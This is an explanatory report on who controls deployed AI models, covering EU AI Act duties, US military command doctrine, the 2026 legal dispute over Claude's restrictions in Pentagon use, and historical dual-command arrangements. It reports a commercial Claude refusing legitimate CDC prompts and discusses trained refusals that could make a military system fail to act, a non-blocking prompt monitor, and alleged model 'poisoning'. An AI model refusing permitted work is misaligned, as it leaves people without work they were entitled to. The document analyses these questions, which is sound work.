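Who can do what with a model depends largely on how the customer gets it. A customer may send each request over the internet to the provider's servers, or run a copy on a network with no outside connection. It may also buy a product from a firm that has built someone else's model into it, or download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model itself. The table shows who can usually do what in each case, though contracts and technical details vary. "Developer" means the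 company that trained the model.

| Power | Provider's servers | Customer's isolated network | Another firm's product | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and update | Developer, often for all customers at once | Developer makes new versions; customer decides whether to install them | Developer changes the model; product firm chooses which model to use | Whoever runs the copy |
| Set instructions and filters | Developer sets the outer limits; customer adds its own instructions | Customer, apart from behaviour that training built into the model | Product firm, within the developer's limits; customer gets the settings on offer | Whoever runs the copy |
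| Give access to tools and data | Customer, plus developer for built-in tools such as web search | Customer | Product firm; customer can withhold its own data | Whoever runs the copy |
| Watch use | Developer and customer | Customer | Product firm; developer too if it hosts the model; customer sees the results | Whoever runs the copy |
| Stop | Developer for everyone; customer for itself | Customer; developer can withhold updates | Any of the three, each for its own part | Whoever runs the copy; developer can only stop offering downloads |

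The effect of a stop order addressed to the developer depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the order can end all use within minutes. If people have downloaded the weights, the order prevents new downloads from the developer but leaves every existing copy running. If the model runs on an isolated network, the developer needs the customer's help to change anything. How much influence the developer keeps on such a network became an issue in the dispute over the use of Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, on US military networks.

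### What the EU AI Act requires of each party

The EU AI Act assigns most duties by role, largely regardless of who holds which power. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current text. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as deciding who gets into a school, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

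Article 16 lists the provider's duties. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's technical requirements. The provider must also run a quality management system, keep documents and prove compliance when an authority asks. If the provider has reason to think that a system on the market does not comply, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately.

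Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor how it works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act against systems already on the market.

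The Act does take account of practical control in a few places. Providers and deployers must both keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The provider's duty to correct a faulty system has no such limit. If the system runs on a customer's isolated network, the provider can send an update or announce a recall, but depends on the customer to act on it.

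Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap here because, in their reading, nothing clearly obliges the deployer to carry out the measures the provider specifies.

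They may be overstating this. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to imply that deployers will implement those measures. But if the provider writes only that a qualified person should supervise the tool, the deployer's duty is just as vague.

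### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it does one of these things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently in this case.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by setting up a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

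A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the original conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the model on new data might count, but moving a setting within a range the provider had planned for normally would not.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so suppliers of general-purpose systems have an obvious reason to say so in their terms. A company that makes the change anyway, whether or not it has read the terms, takes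 on a provider's duties without any right under Article 25 to the original provider's help.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would limit the value of such disclaimers. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system still counts as high-risk if the provider's other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. In that case the supplier would have had a provider's duties from the start.

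### Most of these duties do not apply yet

Articles 14, 16, 25 and 26 were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had separate duties since August 2025.

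The rules apply to a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

For medical devices, even the content of the duties is somewhat uncertain. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit some of the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. It can't use this power to limit Article 26, which sets out the hospital's duties, so those look more settled than its supplier's.

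### How the American military divides control

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Armed forces have their own long experience of dividing control, though, and American doctrine has a name for each part. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 1*, in an older edition from 2017, defines three kinds of authority over a unit:

- **Operational control** is the authority to organise and employ forces, assign them tasks and set their objectives. This is narrower than the general meaning of the term used for AI systems above. It does not include logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation or unit training.
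- **Tactical control** is limited to directing a unit's movements and manoeuvres for a particular mission or task.
- **Administrative control** covers supply, equipment, personnel, training and discipline.

Suppose the US Army lends an engineering company to a joint task force after a flood. The task force commander has operational control and decides that the company will repair bridges. A local commander with tactical control tells it which bridge to go to this morning. The Army still supplies spare parts and disciplines any soldier who steals fuel. The task force commander can suspend an officer from duty and recommend a new posting, but the Army handles further discipline unless a superior has specifically delegated it.

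In the American military, departments such as the Army organise, train and equip forces, and combatant commands such as Central Command conduct operations with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Before Congress clarified the chain of command in 1986, it was not always clear which side was in charge, and some observers blamed this for failed operations in the early 1980s. When a force moves from one command to another, doctrine now requires a statement of exactly which authority the new commander gains and the old one gives up. Few software contracts are likely to be as explicit about who can change a model.

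In military terms, a company that chooses an AI agent's tasks has something like operational control, an employee who types a particular request has something like tactical control, and the provider that trains and maintains the model has something like administrative control. The comparison is imperfect because training determines much of what a model does in use, so a provider with only "administrative" powers can quickly change how a customer's system behaves. American commanders who disagree also have a common superior who can settle the matter, while a hospital and its software supplier have only their contract and the courts.

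### A hospital that cannot correct its own software

Suppose it is 2029, and a hospital in an EU country uses a tool that sorts X-rays so that doctors read the urgent ones first. A supplier put the tool on the market that year and runs it on its own servers. The tool often marks children's broken wrists as not urgent. The hospital reports this, and a national authority orders the hospital to fix the fault within 30 days.

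The hospital now has a legal duty it can't carry out, because only the supplier can retrain the model or change how it ranks images. If the fault means that the tool doesn't comply with the Act, the supplier has its own duty under Article 20, but the authority's 30-day deadline doesn't apply to that duty.

The hospital can still send every child's X-ray straight to a doctor, or stop using the tool altogether. It can therefore obey an order to "correct the fault or stop using the tool" on its own, but not an order only to "correct the fault". If it stopped using the tool, though, doctors would go back to reading X-rays in order of arrival, and an adult with a collapsed lung might wait longer.

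The supplier knows how it trained and tested the model, but it also needs the hospital's information about which children turned out to have fractures. A contract has to set out how the two will share what they know.

| Task | Who has the duty | Who has the means | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Supplier, working with the hospital that reported the risk | Supplier has the model and test results; hospital has the scans and diagnoses | A deadline for the supplier's analysis, and a lawful way to share cases |
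| Correct the model | Hospital under the order; supplier under Article 20 | Supplier | A duty to act on orders addressed to the hospital, within the authority's deadline |
| Protect patients meanwhile | Hospital | Hospital | A right to switch the tool off, wholly or for some patients, without paying for it |
| Prove that the correction worked | Supplier, which must show compliance; hospital, which must cooperate | Supplier has the documents; either may have the logs | Access to test results and logs, for the hospital and the authority |
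| Avoid new faults | Supplier | Supplier | Notice before each update, and a right to return to the previous version |

The AI Act doesn't oblige the supplier to agree to these terms. Article 25 requires a written agreement about information, technical access and other assistance, but only between the provider and the companies that supply its model, tools or components. The hospital is entitled to instructions for use and has to negotiate for most of the rest. It should do so before it signs, since it will have little leverage once its doctors depend on the tool. A large hospital group could probably insist on these terms, while a small clinic on a standard subscription may have to accept what the supplier offers.

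Even a good contract leaves the hospital answerable to the authority. If the supplier misses the deadline, the hospital has still failed to comply with the order, though it may be able to recover its losses from the supplier. If the contract let the hospital retrain the tool, doing so could count as a substantial modification and make the hospital the provider.

The authority could avoid much of this by dealing with the supplier. Gardhouse and colleagues list the powers available under the AI Act and the EU's general law on product checks, which include requiring corrections, imposing fines and restricting or withdrawing a system. In some circumstances, an authority can also ask an internet company to cut off customers' connection to the system. That would work if the X-ray tool ran on its supplier's servers, although other hospitals could lose access too, but it would not affect a copy on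 an isolated network.

### Responsibility spread over many parties

The hospital example involves only two companies, but in practice the supplier may have built its tool on another company's general-purpose model and connected it to software from several more. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", an established term for cases where responsibility, control and knowledge are so scattered that nobody has a complete view of the risk.

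Gardhouse and colleagues mainly object that the AI Act gives duties to parties that lack the information to meet them. Under Article 14, for example, the provider of a high-risk system must help people interpret its output and detect its failures, which requires knowing a good deal about how the underlying model behaves. They argue that the disclosures the Act requires from model developers are not detailed enough for this.

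The developer, by contrast, knows the model but can't foresee every risk that appears once somebody connects it to particular tools in a particular workplace. So neither company can do the whole risk assessment, and the deployer, which sees the tool at work every day, usually has less technical knowledge than either.

The Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them the information those companies need to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge this catch-all duty. It could be demanding if authorities interpret it strictly. Their criticism is based on the text of the law, and nobody can check it against experience because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

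The makers of tools for agents are harder to regulate. An agent may depend on a third company's software to search records, send messages or make payments, and that software can account for much of the agent's capability and risk. If the software's maker supplies neither an AI system nor a general-purpose model, it falls outside the Act's main categories and has no duties under Article 16 or 26. The agent's provider has to answer for the whole system, including a tool that it didn't write and may not be able to inspect.

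The Act still applies to some companies outside its categories, because the written agreement that Article 25 requires also covers suppliers of tools, services and components for high-risk systems. Article 25 leaves the details to the two companies and exempts tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models and certain AI systems, may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts alone will produce enough cooperation. As a start, they suggest using the AI Office or another central body to pool the information already collected under the Act.

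Control is spread further when agents deal with other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs all the agents and can change or stop any of them. In a shared marketplace, several organisations accept common rules, and each gives up some control. On the open internet, there is no central authority. If a hospital's booking agent and an insurer's agent keep cancelling each other's appointments, an order to the hospital can stop only the hospital's agent. For some of the risks in these settings, Reid and colleagues find no existing organisation able to act.

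## What did the dispute over Claude in the US military show?

Anthropic's model Claude was already running on American military systems when the company and the Pentagon disagreed about how the military could use it. Anthropic had trained the model but couldn't see or stop what the military did with the copies it had supplied. In 2026, two courts ruled on the dispute. They considered many of the same facts but reached different conclusions about whether Anthropic's influence over the model made the company a security risk.

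### Claude's military use before the dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret projects, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

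Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's decision.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put a similar term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

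The department could have complied with both the law and Anthropic's terms by not using Claude for those two purposes. The direct conflict was over the contract, because no contract can allow every lawful use and also forbid two uses that might be lawful.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft terms for three months. Two episodes during that time worried the department. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a prohibition. Then an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, says Anthropic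 gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, press reports that identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

The second episode is hard to judge. The California record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Anthropic took no known action to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

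On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The California judge, Rita Lin, later found these threats hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

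Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### Two designations under two statutes

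Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department relied on two legal authorities, section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On 5 March its chief information officer ordered that Anthropic's products be removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

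Anthropic had to fight the designations in separate courts. A company challenging a FASCSA exclusion petitions the D.C. Circuit directly, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement in federal district court in California. It filed both cases on 9 March.

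The first rulings differed. Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

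### Who controlled what

Lin's order of 27 August describes how powers over Claude Gov were divided while it was running. These facts come largely from statements by Anthropic's staff, but the government did not contest them, though it had good reason to.

| Power | Anthropic | The department, its contractors and cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Yes | No |
| Test a new version and approve its use | Responds to feedback and requests | Yes |
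| Change an installed model | No | Only by replacing it with a new version |
| See the military's prompts | No | Yes |
| Enforce the two prohibitions | By contract only | Can comply or not in practice |
| Stop using the model | No power to shut it down | Yes |

Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. But Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitor couldn't block a prompt or change the model's answer.

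If an analyst had used Claude Gov to track thousands of Americans in breach of the policy, Anthropic would not have known unless somebody told the company. It could then have complained or sued, but it could not have switched the model off. The model might have refused the task if Anthropic's training had made it inclined to.

An installed Claude model is static. Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement, which the department tests before accepting. Some of the department's official reasons for the designation conflict with this. Michael's memo of 2 March described a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model in the middle of a military operation. It also claimed that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

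In a court statement on 17 March, Michael repeated the warning about interference during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. Lin thought the department could have avoided its original mistake by showing Anthropic the reasons for the designation before acting on them.

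### The refused prompts at the CDC

The government's best example of Claude failing an agency came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. In 2025 the CDC was using a general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the CDC. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with how Anthropic handled the problem.

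Claude's refusals at the CDC show that a developer's safety measures can obstruct legitimate government work even when nobody intends it. A military unit under attack couldn't wait for a correction the way a public health agency can. But the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, which had filters that could intervene during use as well as restrictions from training. Claude Gov had no such filters, so the refusals are weak evidence about how it would have behaved.

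### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Both statutes let the department exclude a supplier to protect its information systems, but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
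| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, 2–1 |

Judge Lin held that the section 3252 definition covers hidden acts such as sabotage and hacking. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in contract talks. Lin found no reason to suspect that the company would secretly damage its own model, and wrote that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms.

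The department had also skipped some of the safeguards in the law. It told Congress that no milder measure would work but did not discuss any. Its rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

The argument in the D.C. Circuit was largely about the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that nearby words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress was concerned with hostile conduct. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as taking "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse some tasks is manipulating it, whatever the developer's reasons. Katsas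 wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

The two rulings can therefore both be right about their own statutes, as the D.C. Circuit pointed out. The department can also obey both, because Lin's judgment doesn't require it to buy or use Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her objection that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. She wrote that Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from dangers such as foreign sabotage, and that this was very different from an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical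 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Henderson's worry about the scope of the law seems justified. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition they all manipulate their products. The department must still find that a risk is significant and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but suppliers will have little protection if a court defers heavily to the department on those findings. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's discussions describes different threats.

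The majority does have the plainer reading of some of the text. Congress wrote "any person" in FASCSA and "an adversary" in section 3252, and it would be odd if the two phrases meant the same thing.

### Control through training and control during use

Lin emphasised that Anthropic could do almost nothing after the military had installed Claude. The order describes the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic was "incapable of enforcing" by technical means. Katsas emphasised what the company could do before installation, and the majority found it "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it.

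These statements mostly concern different moments, so they conflict less than they seem to. Training happens before delivery and affects every later use, so Anthropic could influence a military operation without being able to intervene in it. For example, if Anthropic trained a model to refuse help with autonomous weapons, the model might refuse on an isolated military network years later, without anyone at the company knowing.

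*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. According to Lin's order, however, the department decides when to install each new version and tests it on tasks similar to its intended uses.

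The remaining influence is less worrying if the tests are good. If a model consistently refuses to identify targets, testers will probably find out before anyone installs it. But they could miss a refusal that occurs only in a rare combination of circumstances, because a military can't rehearse every emergency. However, the government offered Lin no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it admitted that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. The D.C. Circuit required less of the department and accepted that its concern was reasonable.

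Lin's factual account of control during use is stronger, particularly because the government abandoned its own. The majority was right that training is also a lasting form of control, but a rival developer could train its model to refuse the same tasks. The department distinguished Anthropic from its rivals by the company's insistence on the two prohibitions and its public criticism.

### Contract terms or public criticism?

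The judges also disagreed about the department's motives. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) contains much of the majority's reasoning.

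Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only when the talks broke down. Lin answered a similar argument by pointing out that the two prohibitions were also old. The department had praised Claude for two years under them and recorded no concern about supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public.

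In his statement of 26 February, Amodei rejected the contract term and criticised the government's position, so we can't tell from the order of events which the department was reacting to. Michael's memo supports both readings. Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and also that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin was also judging actions that went beyond ending a contract over its terms, which would be ordinary business. Hegseth had announced a ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic for any purpose, and the government admitted that no statute allowed the ban.

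### Should a supplier be able to limit lawful uses?

The military's case, which doesn't depend on Anthropic being hostile, is that elected politicians, courts and commanders decide which military actions are lawful and answer for them. If a supplier adds its own prohibitions, an unelected private company partly decides how the country fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that "operational control" belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

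Even a sensible prohibition also creates a practical problem, because somebody has to interpret it. Suppose Claude helps to sort incoming missiles, and an attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each interception. Officers and the company's lawyers might disagree about whether the system had become an autonomous weapon, and there would be no time to call the company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a think tank that supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Even an early analysis on Lawfare, which argued that the designation exceeded the law, conceded that Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues".

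Anthropic argues that a developer knows things about its product that a customer may not. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude couldn't carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough given the consequences of a mistake. Other manufacturers routinely specify what their products are safe for. Amodei also accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

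This argument is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance, because a developer is well placed to judge how often its model misidentifies a target. Anthropic gave one technical reason for the surveillance ban, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That may be true, but it's a question for Congress, and Anthropic knows no more about it than many other people.

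But a supplier doesn't need special expertise to turn down work. It can refuse because of its values, just as the department can refuse to buy a product with conditions attached. Lin and Thayer agree on that much. If each side had only exercised its right to refuse, the department would have bought another model and Anthropic would have lost the contract.

The department argued that this would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach its systems through a subcontractor. That concern is reasonable, although Michael's memo did not mention it. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably handle it. The concern might justify keeping Claude out of military systems, but it does not explain why every civilian agency had to stop using Claude too.

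### What contractors may and may not do

FASCSA is now the most important law for the department's contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the department can still require contractors to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for it.

| Use of Claude by a military contractor | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| In work for the department | Prohibited |
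| In work for other federal agencies | Allowed, if the agency wants it |
| In commercial work unrelated to the department | Allowed |
| As a tool for writing software that the department will use | Risky, and probably prohibited |

The last row causes the most difficulty. During the California case, the Justice Department said that a contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Justice Department added that the Department of War could still forbid such use in other ways. The assurance covered only the section 3252 designation, which Lin has since set aside, so a contractor would be unwise to rely on it under FASCSA.

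Older work is also a problem. If an engineer used Claude to write part of a logistics program in 2025, the contractor may not know which lines Claude wrote or whether they have to be replaced. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products made partly with Anthropic's tools. After the appeal ruling, one of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), also complained about the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

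Not all government agencies have treated Anthropic as a danger. According to April 2026 news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. In the petition, it argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also argues that the department bypassed the law's rules on notice, denied Anthropic due process and retaliated against the company for its speech.

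The government opposed the request for rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept, because the majority's definition of manipulation would fit nearly any AI supplier. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on. In early December, no decision on the request was known, and the FASCSA designation remained in force.

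## What happened when earlier systems had two commanders?

One of the Pentagon's fears about Claude was that a company would have a say during a military operation. Organisations have run dangerous operations under two commanders before, sometimes deliberately, and in several cases official investigators reconstructed what went wrong almost minute by minute.

Armies normally avoid conflicting orders through unity of command, the principle that everyone in an operation takes orders from a single commander, who is responsible for the result. The commander can have any number of advisers and inspectors, but they don't give orders to the troops. The Red Army, the UN force in Bosnia, the airlines and the owner of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig all departed from this principle, for reasons that seemed good at the time.

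### Commissars in the Red Army

The Bolsheviks had few trained officers of their own when they built the Red Army in 1918, so they recruited tens of thousands from the old imperial army. Because they distrusted many of these officers, they assigned each commander a political officer, called a commissar, and orders needed both signatures.

In April 1918 Leon Trotsky, who ran the Red Army, issued an order meant to keep the jobs of commander and commissar separate. The commander answered for the military merits of a plan. The commissar's signature on an operational order meant only that the commander had no counter-revolutionary motive. A commissar who thought an attack foolish was supposed to let it go ahead and complain to the next level up. He could hold up an order only if he had a well-founded suspicion of treachery.

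The commissar's veto was narrow on paper, but it must have been hard to apply. A retreat ordered by an incompetent officer looks much like one ordered by a disloyal officer, and a commissar who let a disloyal officer's order stand could expect severe punishment.

The Soviet leadership abolished and restored the system repeatedly over the next 24 years.

| Date | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
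| 1918 | Commissars countersign commanders' orders | Distrust of former imperial officers |
| From 1925 | Gradual return to a single commander | The civil war was over, and more commanders belonged to the Communist Party |
| May 1937 | Commissars return as the commanders' equals | Stalin's purge of the officer corps |
| August 1940 | Commissars become deputies under the commander | Poor results in the war against Finland |
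| July 1941 | Commissars return again | The German invasion, with huge losses and fears of collapse |
| October 1942 | Commissars become deputies again | Commanders had proved their loyalty and gained experience, and the army needed quicker decisions and more officers |

The leadership mostly wanted a second signature when it distrusted its commanders, and dropped the requirement when it worried more about how well they fought. July 1941 fits this pattern least well, because the leadership wanted the second signature even though the army was fighting for survival. The leadership seems to have feared disloyalty and panic even more than slow decisions.

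It is hard to tell how much damage the commissars did. The Red Army fought badly against Finland, but Stalin had recently had many of its most experienced officers shot or imprisoned. It won at Stalingrad soon after the change of October 1942, but by then it also had better equipment and more capable generals. The stronger evidence is that the leadership, which cared greatly about political control, twice stopped requiring commissars to countersign orders because of its experience in war. Political officers stayed in the army after 1942, but they worked under the commander.

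### Two keys for air attacks in Bosnia

From August 1993, NATO could launch air strikes in Bosnia only if the United Nations also agreed. This was a dual-key arrangement, in which two separate authorities must both consent to an action. Governments have used the same idea to control nuclear weapons. In Bosnia, the arrangement reflected the different risks to the two organisations. NATO had the aircraft, while the UN had thousands of lightly armed peacekeepers on the ground, whom Bosnian Serb forces could kill or take hostage in revenge.

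The fullest official account is *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a report by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. Annan had run UN peacekeeping during much of the war, so he was partly judging his own decisions.

Under the rules of 9 August 1993, the UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, each air strike needed the agreement of both the UN's Force Commander and NATO's commander in southern Europe. The UN also insisted on distinguishing air strikes from close air support. Close air support was defensive and meant attacking forces that were attacking peacekeepers at that moment. An air strike could hit a distant target, such as an ammunition store, to put pressure on one side.

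NATO and the UN disagreed almost at once about what the arrangement was for. NATO wanted to use the threat of bombing to make the Bosnian Serbs lift their siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials worried about reprisals against their staff.

The first request for air support came in March 1994, when a Serb tank was firing near French peacekeepers at Bihac. Approval took so long that no aircraft attacked. At Gorazde a month later, the UN called in aircraft on two consecutive days, and Serb shelling stopped each time. Serb forces then took about 150 UN personnel hostage. They also shot down a NATO aircraft that had made several passes over a tank because the UN wanted confirmation that the tank was attacking. NATO's commander then refused to approve more attacks on small battlefield targets. By the spring of 1994, each organisation had prevented some air attacks.

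### The requests from Srebrenica

In April 1993, the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica a "safe area". The town, in eastern Bosnia, was surrounded by Bosnian Serb forces and crowded with mainly Muslim civilians. A Dutch battalion was there to protect it when Serb forces attacked on 6 July 1995. The battalion's requests for air support had to pass through three UN headquarters, in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb, before reaching NATO.

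| Date in July 1995 | Reason for the request | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, early afternoon | A Serb tank had fired at a Dutch observation post | Tuzla approved it; Sarajevo discouraged it |
| 8 July, early afternoon | More tank fire had hit the same post | Sarajevo discouraged it and preferred to withdraw the crew |
| 10 July, morning | Serb forces had ignored a UN warning | Some sources remember a request, but no written record exists |
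| 10 July, evening | Serb infantry were advancing on the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved it; the Force Commander in Zagreb put it off until morning |
| 11 July, from 07:45 | Serb forces had not withdrawn, and expected air strikes had not come | Zagreb approved it at 12:17 |

The chief of staff in Sarajevo stopped the first two requests. According to the United Nations report, the officer believed that the Force Commander wanted air power used only as a last resort, and that the situation was not yet that bad. The officer's superiors in Zagreb apparently agreed.

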